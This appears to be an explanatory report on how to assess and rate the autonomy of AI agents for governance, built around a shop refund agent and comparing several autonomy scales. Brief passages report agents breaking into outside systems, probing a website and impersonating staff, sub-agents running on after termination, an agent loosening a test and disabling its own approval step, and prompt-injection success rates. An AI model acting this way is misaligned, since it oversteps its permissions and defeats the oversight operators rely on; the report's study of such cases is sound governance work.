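# Assessing how autonomously an AI system can act, and what that means for its governance

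## What it means for an AI system to act on its environment

The autonomy of an AI system is the degree to which it acts without human involvement. This now matters in practice because many AI systems do more than produce text or predictions for a person to read. They send messages, edit files, run code, make payments and steer vehicles. An AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal is an AI agent. A tool is any software or device through which the system acts, such as a payment interface, and each use of it is a tool call. The system's environment is everything it can observe or change, including files, accounts, other software, physical objects and people. An agent's autonomy affects how closely someone has to watch it, so developers, regulators and the organisations that deploy agents all have reason to assess it.

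Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. Both might run on the same model and reach the same view of a share, but a client can consider the first system's advice to sell and decide not to act on it, while the second system completes the sale before the client reads anything.

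The executing adviser differs in that it has access to the market and needs nobody's approval. A broker could give the adviser that access and still make every order wait for the client's confirmation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the example to illustrate efficacy, which is how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters. Whether the adviser needs approval is a matter of autonomy.

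### From output to effect

The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes how an AI system affects its environment. The system receives input from people or sensors, and its model turns that input into an output, such as a prediction or a recommendation. The environment changes only when an "actuator", which can be a human or a machine, acts on the output.

A credit-scoring system uses payment histories and a set of rules to produce a score, and a bank employee then grants or refuses the loan. The employee is the actuator, and the OECD rates the system as low in autonomy. A fraud detection system that freezes a suspicious bank account acts without such a person. So does a self-driving car, which turns left when its system outputs what amounts to a recommendation to do so.

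In agents built on language models, the actuator is usually ordinary software. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, with the details filled in, a program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is done or something stops it. An engineer can change the program, without changing the model, so that it executes each request at once, holds it for a person to review, caps the amount requested, or refuses it.

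Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and compares the complaint with the shop's policy, and the model produces an output that amounts to "refund this order". The employee is the actuator if the output appears on an employee's screen and the employee makes the payment, whereas the machine is the actuator if the software sends the output straight to the payment interface.

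An AI system's output can do harm even if only a person can act on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when a system can reach the outside world only through people. They still credit ChatGPT-3.5 without tools with some efficacy, because its answers influence what people think and decide. An employee who makes every payment a system recommends provides very little human involvement, because a person counts as involved only to the extent that they might do something else.

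### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role, and the OECD defines each by what the system may do with its output. With a human in the loop, the system acts if the human agrees. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the human vetoes. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human involvement. The OECD places "human support" below all three, where the system cannot act on its output and a person uses or ignores that output at will. Most finer scales refine this idea.

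If the shop employee is at lunch, a customer has to wait for a refund when the employee is in the loop, but the agent sends the money anyway when the employee is on the loop. An employee on the loop also needs enough time to veto a payment. If the payment completes within a second, an employee who is nominally on the loop can only read about refunds that have already happened, and unless the shop can recall them, this hardly differs from having nobody there. One agent can also combine the arrangements, looking up orders freely but waiting for the employee to approve each payment.

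### Where the idea comes from

Engineers worked on this problem long before there were language models. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviews what was known about remotely controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's job changes with the degree of automation. Human divers were reaching their depth limits, the link to a remote vehicle could be slow and noisy, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it.

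A robot arm with hardly any intelligence can act without human involvement while it removes a nut from a bolt. The operator guides the arm to the nut and starts a stored program. The arm then grips the nut, turns it, pulls, and measures the force. If the nut resists, the arm turns it again. Once the nut comes free, control returns to the operator.

Aviation researchers asked the same question about cockpits, and the OECD traces its typology to work that Endsley published in that field in 1987. Guidance for designers of fighter cockpits set out a ten-step scale of automation and reserved the higher steps for functions that were highly reliable and whose failure would have minor consequences.

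Experiments also suggest that which part of a task a person keeps can matter as much as how much of it they keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber automated different parts of a control task. Performance was significantly worse when human and machine generated the options together than when either did so alone. When the machine chose among the options, operators had a lighter workload and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly.

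The idea had entered policy by 2019, when the OECD adopted a definition of an AI system that ended with the statement that such systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, which says that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on it. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a commentary on the revision, explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. On this account, a system's autonomy is always delegated by people. The revision also dropped the words "designed to operate", which the European Union's AI Act has kept. The change may be only editorial, but there is still disagreement about whether autonomy is something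 designed.

### Capability, tools and efficacy

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that capability should be kept separate from autonomy. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a rather weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. People often confuse the two because they assume that a more capable agent is more independent.

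Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose autonomy varies while its model, tools and computer stay the same. In each version, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request. In a more autonomous version, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading, and asks the user for preferences and corrections. The thought experiment shows that a developer could vary autonomy without changing capability, but not how well each version would work. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy. For example, few people will leave an agent alone with work that it usually gets wrong.

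An agent's range of tools is separate from its autonomy, as Feng and colleagues illustrate with two cases. In the first, an agent's only tool is a calculator, but its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background of an application and performs large volumes of calculations unsupervised. The second agent has many tools but less autonomy, because it keeps asking its user for feedback before it goes on. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which tools extend, and they regard agency and autonomy as two levers for governing an agent. A developer worried about the second agent can reduce its agency by taking tools away, or leave the tools and reduce its autonomy by adding approvals.

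The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what is at stake when it acts. A great deal depends on the calculator agent's sums if they feed a payroll, and one payment interface may matter more than twenty ways of searching the web. Efficacy is meant to capture these stakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much control an agent has within its environment and how consequential that environment is for human life and well-being. They place AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at the same level of autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools. But they place them two levels apart on efficacy, since AlphaGo can only change the state of a game while the language model can operate other software.

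The refund agent's capability is its ability to tell a genuine complaint from a false one. Its tools give it access to orders, messages and payments. Its efficacy depends on how much money it can move and how much that money matters to the shop and its customers. Its autonomy depends on whether anyone has to approve a refund first.

### A design decision or a feature of a deployment

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and call it a deliberate design decision. Developers set the level through the constraints they build into the model and the interface. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead describe autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control, which brings it closer to capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models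 as agents, treats autonomy as something the model, the user and the product produce together in a deployment, "not a fixed property of a model or system". A deployment here means one system in one setting, with its model, tools, permissions, users and safeguards.

Claude Code, the company's programming agent, is a good test of the two views. By default it asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often than new ones. The model also limits its own autonomy when it stops to ask a question instead of continuing. The same product can therefore act with quite different degrees of autonomy for two different users.

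A defender of the design view could reply that somebody designed the switch. That is true, but the design only sets a range of possible autonomy. An approval step caps autonomy if users cannot turn it off; otherwise it only gives them a starting point. Where a deployment falls within the range depends on its users, and on whether they read what they approve. Anthropic's account therefore seems better for describing a system in operation. The design view is still useful because the design is most of what can be inspected before release, and because a design decision has an owner who can answer for it. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, as a developer that would share responsibility with its users and that argues in the same study against rules requiring human approval of every action.

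The accounts also differ on who counts as the user. For Feng and colleagues, the user is whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the medical agent checks every step with the chatbot and no person sees the questions, it has low autonomy by their definition but high autonomy by the OECD's, which refers to human involvement. The OECD's definition is safer for governance, because two AI systems consulting each other do not give any person a chance to object.

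### Why governance asks, and what else it has to ask

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an AI system can gain autonomy only if external direction becomes weaker or less frequent. Whoever is responsible for the system then needs another form of oversight, meaning a way for people to approve, monitor, correct or stop what it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a tightly restricted agent, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a means of overriding it. A regulator who cannot tell these agents apart will burden the restricted one unnecessarily or supervise the autonomous one too little. It also becomes harder to trace who should answer for an action when no person took it.

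Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to agreeing, but they make an exception for a system whose efficacy is wholly contained, whose abilities are limited and whose behaviour reliably matches what people want from it. Under this exception, whether full autonomy is acceptable depends on facts about the system other than its level of autonomy. Risk can also be low when autonomy is high: when Anthropic scored tool calls, routine checks of system health ranked near the top for autonomy and near the bottom for risk.

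The consequences of the system's actions are the most obvious of these facts. A refund sent to the wrong customer costs the shop some money, while a self-driving car's mistake may be impossible to undo. Technological maturity matters because keeping humans "out of the loop" has different implications in a two-week trial where engineers read every transcript afterwards than in a service that has replaced the refund desk. Data practices also matter, including how the system's data are collected, sourced, updated, accessed, kept and reused. If the shop's order records lag a day behind, an agent acting alone can refund the same parcel twice, without the employee who might have remembered the first refund. The OECD's framework accordingly treats autonomy as one of more than thirty criteria, which also include maturity, data and effects on people.

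All of these answers can also change over time. Some systems go on learning in use, and according to the OECD commentary, such adaptation can invalidate assurances about safety and performance that held at deployment. Even when the model never changes, a new tool can alter what the agent can do, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent. They offer no exact threshold, but they see a case for reappraising agents regularly, deployment by deployment. If the shop also lets its refund agent change delivery addresses, the assessor (the person who classifies the system) has a new deployment to assess, even though the model has not changed.

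## Describing the system to be assessed

An assessor has to define the system before assessing how autonomous it is. A label like "the refund agent" is not specific enough, because a shop can use the same agent in several ways, and each use is a separate deployment.

### The refund agent in four setups

The online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent decides 1% of them wrongly, or 100 a month, and each wrong refund costs the shop $40. If every wrong decision were a wrong refund and nobody caught any, the shop would lose $4,000 a month. The clerk who handles refunds costs the shop $30 an hour and can check one decision in 30 seconds, so each check costs 25 cents.

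The shop is considering four setups. The model and its error rate are the same in all of them.

| Setup | What the agent does | What the clerk does | If the clerk does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts a decision | Issues the refund | No refund goes out |
| B | Issues the refund once the clerk agrees | Agrees or refuses | No refund goes out |
| C | Issues the refund after an hour | Can veto it within the hour | Every refund goes out |
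| D | Acts at once, but refers one request in ten | Decides the referred requests | The agent still settles nine requests in ten |

### Where the system ends

Researchers who tested a draft of the OECD's classification framework had trouble with its unit of analysis. In their notes, they asked how anyone could know "where the system starts and ends" (OECD, 2021, *OECD Classification Framework: Lessons Learned*).

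An assessor can start from the model and work outwards. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the software between a language model and its environment the harness, and they divide it into eight parts. In the refund agent, the planning part orders the steps and decides when to stop. The memory part selects which order records and earlier notes the model sees. Tool interfaces turn the model's text into lookups, messages and payments, and standing instructions contain the refund policy. A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, while permissions determine which actions need approval. Another part checks outputs and keeps logs. The last part handles timeouts and retries, including preventing a badly handled retry from refunding a customer twice.

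Gertler and colleagues treat the sandbox and the permissions as separate restrictions on the agent because one can fail while the other holds. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files there without authorisation, and an approval rule cannot stop a process that has already escaped. Setups A and B differ in a similar way. In both, no money moves until the clerk acts, but A has no approval rule for payments, and the shop need not connect the agent to the payment interface. In B, the agent has that access and only an approval rule holds back each payment, so a fault in the rule would release money.

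Standing instructions are a weaker limit than software controls because nothing enforces them. If a shop's instructions cap each refund at $200, the assessor should record that cap only if the payment software also refuses larger amounts.

Gertler and colleagues do not count the model or the environment as part of the harness. They concede that the boundary is not always sharp, because developers train models with particular harnesses, and they want the record to include the model's version too. The harness also excludes people, but an assessment of autonomy must include them. The researchers who tested the OECD's draft recommended adding the user to the diagram of the system. By the same reasoning, the description of the refund agent should include the clerk and the clerk's working hours.

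Later checks are less clear-cut. An accountant who reviews the month's refunds may spot a pattern of bad ones and ask an engineer to correct the agent, but those refunds have already been paid. The assessor should record this check and when it happens, so that nobody mistakes it for an approval.

The description should include any other agents the system can give work to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervisor agent whose sub-agents keep running unseen after someone terminates the supervisor. An assessor who looked only at the supervisor would wrongly record that terminating it stops the work. If another agent belongs to a different company, such as the shop's courier, the assessor may be unable to inspect it and should then list its behaviour as unknown.

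### One model, several assessments

Gertler and colleagues collect comparisons of the same model with different harnesses. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another, though with only 50 tasks, this is a difference between one solution and six. A more controlled comparison kept the model and tasks fixed and changed one package of harness settings, which raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Resistance to attack also varies with the harness. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that malicious instructions hidden in working material succeeded against GLM-5.2 in 12.6% of runs with one harness and 54.7% with another.

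Gertler and colleagues rely mainly on programming agents, and they only hypothesize that their scheme extends to other work. But benchmarks are hardly needed to justify assessing each setup's autonomy separately, since the clerk handles every refund in setup A and sees only a tenth of the requests in setup D.

Separate assessments take time, and there is a good argument for testing models under identical conditions. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model in the same plain harness. It avoids commercial products because a score obtained inside one partly reflects the product's engineering, and nobody can reproduce the score once the product changes. This is a sensible way to choose a model. But the shop's own harness can also affect the results, so the shop cannot assume that a score from the plain harness will hold there.

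The OECD distinguishes AI "in the lab" (a system's conception and development) from AI "in the field" (its use and evolution after deployment). An assessor can examine the data, the model and the task in the lab. The criteria on affected people and economic context apply only in the field, where the users, the scale of deployment and the system's capabilities can also change. The OECD includes autonomy in the task criteria, which implies that an assessor can examine it in the lab. This is only partly true for the refund agent. A developer can measure the error rate on old requests and see that setup C includes a veto, but whether anyone is at the desk to use it depends on the shop.

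The lab is also less separate from the field than the terms suggest. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents in a third-party evaluation probed the organisation's site and impersonated staff, but reached no private data.

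OpenAI ran its evaluations without the safeguards of its released products. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's later finding that a production harness and system prompt can make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. This figure comes from preliminary experiments with a single evaluation, so it does not show how effective safeguards are in general. It suggests, however, that an assessor should treat a test environment as a separate deployment.

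### The record

The assessor's record should have one line for every action the system can take, including actions nobody expects it to take. For the refund agent in setup C, it might begin like this:

| Action | Who can trigger it | Who can stop it | What the log keeps | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Any customer, by writing in | An engineer, by switching the agent off | Time and order number | Whether the agent can open other customers' orders |
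| Send a message | Any customer, by writing in | Nobody, once it has gone | Full text | Whether a promise in a message binds the shop |
| Issue a refund | Any customer, by writing in | The clerk, within the hour | Amount, account, time and any veto | Whether the payment interface accepts amounts above the order's price |
| Save a note on a customer | The agent, after any request | The clerk, by deleting the note | Nothing | Which later decisions the note affects |

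The list of triggers should include events, such as a new email or a database change, and anyone whose text reaches the model. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported flaw in a link between the code editor Cursor and the database service Supabase. The flaw could let text from users take effect with the agent's own authority.

For each way of stopping an action, the assessor should note how quickly it works and whether it also stops any sub-agents. If an action needs approval, the record should show whether the approval covers only that action or all later ones too, and whether the person can withdraw it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few of them let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, although most of the five commercial agents it examined did.

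Logs are most useful when they record what changed in the environment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a model's statement that it has booked a flight from the state of the booking system afterwards. Likewise, the refund entries in the shop's log should come from the payment system, not the agent's summary of its work.

The column for unknowns needs consistent wording. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. A blank cell could mean either, and an assessor who reads "no known way to stop the agent" as "no way to stop it" may reach the wrong conclusion.

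The entries above the table are the date, the model and harness versions, the name of whoever is responsible for the deployment, and a pointer to a description of its data. The versions matter because harnesses change between releases, and even during a run if agents can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that loosens a test, gives a new tool permission to change files, and then disables the approval requirement for that tool. Each edit might not look alarming by itself, so the record has to include all of them in order.

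### How much developers publish

An assessor who buys an agent will want to fill in much of the record from the developer's documents. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index shows how much those documents cover. Staufer and colleagues searched public sources for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

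They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). In the part on safety, evaluation and impact, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information on testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a formal document on a system's safety and evaluation. The others had at most a document about the underlying model.

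Developers were more open about autonomy. Staufer and colleagues could place the agents on Feng and colleagues' five-step scale, which runs from a user who directs everything to one who only observes. Chat assistants mostly fell on steps 1 to 3 and browser agents on steps 4 and 5. Business agents often ran on steps 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them, triggered by an event rather than a person. Information about control was less complete. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but not four others that could act autonomously. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once. Twelve agents either gave users no usage statistics or only notified them when they reached a limit.

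Developers of highly autonomous agents did not disclose more about safety. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of these disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

These figures measure what companies publish, and a company may test its agent thoroughly without publishing the results. The sample also favours well-known, general-purpose products, so it excludes both specialised systems, such as the refund agent, and agents that companies use only internally. Many of the products will have changed since the end of 2025. The earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers gave plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing them cannot show a trend.

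A buyer therefore ends up with a record that has many unknowns, and can reduce them only by questioning the developer or testing the product. Assessors who guess at these unknowns are likely to disagree with one another.

### Mistakes in describing a system

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone can give regulators and buyers false assurance, because safety-relevant behaviour also depends on planning, tools, memory and policies. Assessors may have little else to go on, but if they assessed the refund agent's model instead of its deployment, they would give all four setups the same result.

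Assessors can also miss permissions that the agent inherits. Suppose an engineer connects the refund agent through the clerk's login, and the clerk can also change customers' bank details. The agent can now change them too, although nobody decided that it should and no design document mentions it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents, would check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits through delegation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends narrowing that authority at each handover. An assessor can find inherited permissions by first listing what each login and access key allows, then comparing the list with what the designers intended.

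A documented human check may not always take place. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval of actions by default, but Staufer and colleagues note that agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. In other products, an AI performs the check instead of a person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. An assessor should not record an AI guardrail as human approval.

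An assessor can use simple arithmetic to find a missing check. In setup B, checking 10,000 decisions a month at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, so a clerk with 40 hours for the job cannot be spending that long on each one. In setup C, suppose the clerk works five eight-hour shifts a week and requests arrive evenly around the clock. The clerk can veto refunds requested during a shift or in the hour before it, which covers 45 of the week's 168 hours. For the other 73% of requests, about 7,300 a month, the one-hour veto period passes while nobody is at the desk.

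## Assigning an autonomy level

An autonomy level is a step on a defined scale of autonomy. Once the assessor knows from the record what a system can do and who can stop it, they can choose a scale and assign a level. No scale is standard, and the numbers on different scales do not match. In setup B, for example, the refund agent pays once the clerk agrees, which puts it at the second of the OECD's four levels and arguably at the fourth of Feng and colleagues' five.

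### Who has to agree

The OECD rates a system's action autonomy by the role a person plays in its actions. A system that cannot act on its output has no action autonomy. Otherwise, its autonomy is low if a person must approve its actions (human in the loop), medium if a person can veto them (human on the loop), and high if it acts without human involvement (human out of the loop).

An assessor can usually find the level by working out what happens when the person does nothing. If nothing happens, the system is at one of the two lower levels, depending on whether it has the means to act, such as a connection to the payment interface. If the action goes ahead, the system is at one of the two higher levels, depending on whether anyone had a chance to stop it.

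The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a scale that follows the stages of a task instead. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) defines its three levels. With perception autonomy, a system flags information and leaves a person to evaluate it, decide and act. With decision autonomy, it also produces a prediction or recommendation, but a person has to act on it. With action autonomy, it does all of this without a person. A refund system with perception autonomy might highlight messages that mention broken parcels, while one with decision autonomy would recommend a refund. In Aiken's tests, people applied these three names more consistently than "high", "medium" and "low".

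### What role the person has

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest actions but carries them out only after the user approves. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. User and agent both plan and work, often in parallel, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. For a research report, the user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis.

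At level 3, the agent takes the lead and the user becomes a consultant, who can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over or edit the output directly. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. For example, a level 3 agent would ask the user what format the report should take, while a level 4 agent would ask the user only to confirm a format it had already picked. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

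An earlier scale describes the AI's role instead. Morris and colleagues published it in 2023 as part of a proposal for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, lists the scale's five steps. The AI is a tool when a person controls the task and automates only mundane parts of it, a consultant when it does a substantial part but only when asked, and a collaborator when the two work as equals. It is an expert when it leads the work while a person gives guidance or does subtasks, and an agent when it is fully autonomous.

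The two scales are easy to confuse because they use "consultant" differently. The term refers to the AI at Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but to the user at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Morris and colleagues also expect higher levels of autonomy to become available as AI becomes more capable, whereas Feng and colleagues assume a capable agent can operate at any level.

### Levels borrowed from cars

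The best-known scale of autonomy is J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) standard for driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces J3016 back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea vehicles, and cites the standard as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 a single automated system assists. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the driver no longer needs to intervene under those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive itself under all conditions.

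Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt this scale to AI agents in general. They refer to the "principal", meaning whoever directs the system:

- **A.0, no autonomy:** the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted:** it automates a single task, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
- **A.2, partial:** it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.
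- **A.3, intermediate:** it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- **A.4, high:** it does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- **A.5, full:** it does all tasks without oversight or control.

The level numbers do not match exactly. A car at SAE level 3 needs no input from the driver while its conditions hold, whereas a system at A.3 still depends on a person for critical decisions. An assessor also has to decide what the refund agent's tasks are before saying whether it does "most" of them, while the parts of driving are already well known. Even in setup A, the agent does most of the tasks if looking up the order, reading the complaint and applying the policy count as three, but not if they count as a single task called "preparing a decision".

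### The refund agent on five scales

The table places the four setups on each scale, considering only the payment of refunds. The agent only drafts decisions in A, needs the clerk's agreement in B, can be vetoed within one hour in C, and pays at once in D unless it refers the request.

| Scale | What it measures | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Who must agree | None | Low | Medium | High |
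| CSET (Aiken) | Which stages the system completes alone | Decision | Decision | Action | Action |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1, operator | 4, approver (or 1) | Between 4 and 5 | 4, approver |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 2, consultant | 4, expert | Between 4 and 5 | 4, expert |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much of the work is automated, and when | A.1 | A.3 | A.4 (or A.2) | A.4 |

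Several of these placements are debatable. For setup B, an assessor could defend either the approver level or level 1. The clerk only agrees or refuses, which seems to fit an approver. But Feng and colleagues also say that an agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, and their level 1 includes agents that wait for approval of whatever they suggest.

Setup C does not fit neatly on their scale. The agent does not need the clerk, as at level 5, but the clerk can stop an individual refund, which an observer at level 5 cannot do. C is also hard to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The agent's share of the work fits A.4, while the clerk's duty to stay ready to intervene fits A.2. Each of their levels combines the agent's share of the work with the human's duty to intervene, and these usually correspond to the same level, but in C they do not.

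The scales also rank C and D differently. The OECD's scale puts D higher, because nobody can stop nine out of ten refunds in D. On Feng and colleagues' scale, C is at least as high as D, because the agent regularly needs the clerk in D but never in C. For payments, the OECD's order seems right as long as somebody is at the desk, since the clerk in C can then prevent any particular mistake.

CSET's scale cannot separate A from B, although a faulty approval rule could release money only in B.

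All these placements treat the clerk as the user. But under Feng and colleagues' definition, the user is the customer, who makes the initial request and can then only wait for an answer. Applying that definition literally would put all four setups at or near level 5. An assessor who uses their scale should say whose role the level describes.

### Scales published in 2026

The newer scales differ mainly in whether a level describes what a system may do or what it can do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, keep two scales so that nobody mixes them up. The authors, who work at ExxonMobil, rate capability from C1 (recognising patterns) to C5 (running a whole operation). This rating sets an upper limit on the allowed autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5:

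- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent to do a small, bounded task.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent recommends, and people carry everything out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out a workflow under supervision.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set only policies.

The company that designed the scale describes two systems in use, and it holds both one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can pursue the whole goal by itself (C4), but the company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but it may only advise (A2) because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment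 once it is in the well. These are only two cases, both from the company that designed the scale, but they show that permission and capability can differ in practice.

Zheng and colleagues also build reversibility into their levels. At A3, an agent may act without approval if people can reverse its actions or limit the damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates reversibility from autonomy, because whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and how practical it is to undo, not on who authorised it. This separation is better for an assessor. If the shop's bank stopped recalling mistaken refunds, each mistake would cost more, but the clerk's part in the decision would be the same.

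The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to the OECD's. At A0 an agent only observes, at A1 it may recommend, at A2 it may act after a required approval, and at A3 it may act alone within set limits. At A4 it may also delegate limited authority to subordinate agents or other actors. Setup A would be at A1 and setup B at A2, but C and D would both be at A3 because the scale has no step for a veto. A4 also adds delegation, which is separate from whether a person must approve the agent's actions. An agent could delegate work and still wait for a person to approve every payment, and the scale has no obvious place for such an agent.

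Other recent work uses "autonomy" for something closer to capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as how complex a task an agent can reliably handle without human help. On the six-level scale that Mirsky proposed in 2025, an L2 agent carries out well-defined subtasks alone, while an L3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a person.

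*Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at L2 on Mirsky's scale. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. On the OECD's scale, sending an email without anyone's agreement counts as high action autonomy. A low level on Mirsky's scale can therefore mean that an agent needs closer supervision, and assessors should not assume from it that the agent is being supervised.

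Some fields are developing their own scales. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels for medical agents. At the first level, an agent answers queries or fills in a draft report, and a clinician confirms every decision. At the second, the agent breaks up the task and chooses tools itself, but a clinician still reviews its results before any clinical action. No current system fully reaches the third level. The first two levels differ in how much the agent does before a clinician reviews its work, a difference the OECD's scale does not measure.

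### A level for each type of action

The OECD's four levels are the most practical choice for individual actions. They are defined by human involvement, rather than by the involvement of a user who may be another program, and an assessor can check them against permissions, logs and working hours. They are less useful for designing how a person and an agent should work together. The agent has low action autonomy whether a clerk studies each case or clicks "agree" all day, and Feng and colleagues' roles better describe what the person contributes.

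Whichever scale assessors use, they should assign a level to each type of action, because one agent often has several levels at once. Zeltser (2026) recommends this in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* for agents that do cybersecurity work. A security team decides how much authority to grant for each type of action and records the decisions in a table that includes the autonomy level, who answers for it and when the grant expires. An expiry date is useful in any assessor's record because it makes someone review the permission.

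An assessor can proceed in four steps:

1. Take each action in the record, and split it if different rules apply to different cases, such as refunds above and below a cap.
2. Work out what happens if no person does anything, and whether anyone could stop the action in time.
3. Write down the conditions under which the level holds, and add a line for the times when they fail.
4. Report the highest level reached, together with the action that reaches it.

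For setup C, the result looks like this:

| Action | Level | When the level holds |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | High | Always |
| Send a message | High | Always |
| Issue a refund | Medium | When the clerk is at the desk during the veto period |
| Issue a refund | High | At all other times, about 7,300 requests a month |
| Save a note on a customer | High | Always, though the clerk can delete the note later |

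The shop designed setup C for medium autonomy, but it reaches high autonomy, even for refunds, because most refunds go out while nobody is at the desk. The shop could keep it at medium by running the veto period only during the clerk's shifts, but customers who write on a Friday night would then wait until Monday.

If the summary reported only the highest level, almost every agent would be rated high, because almost every agent looks things up without asking. The summary should therefore leave out actions that only read information and name the actions that determine the level. For setup C, it might read "high for messages, notes and refunds outside the clerk's hours; medium for other refunds". The full record still includes the line for looking up orders, because an agent that can read other customers' orders may harm them.

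### Hard cases

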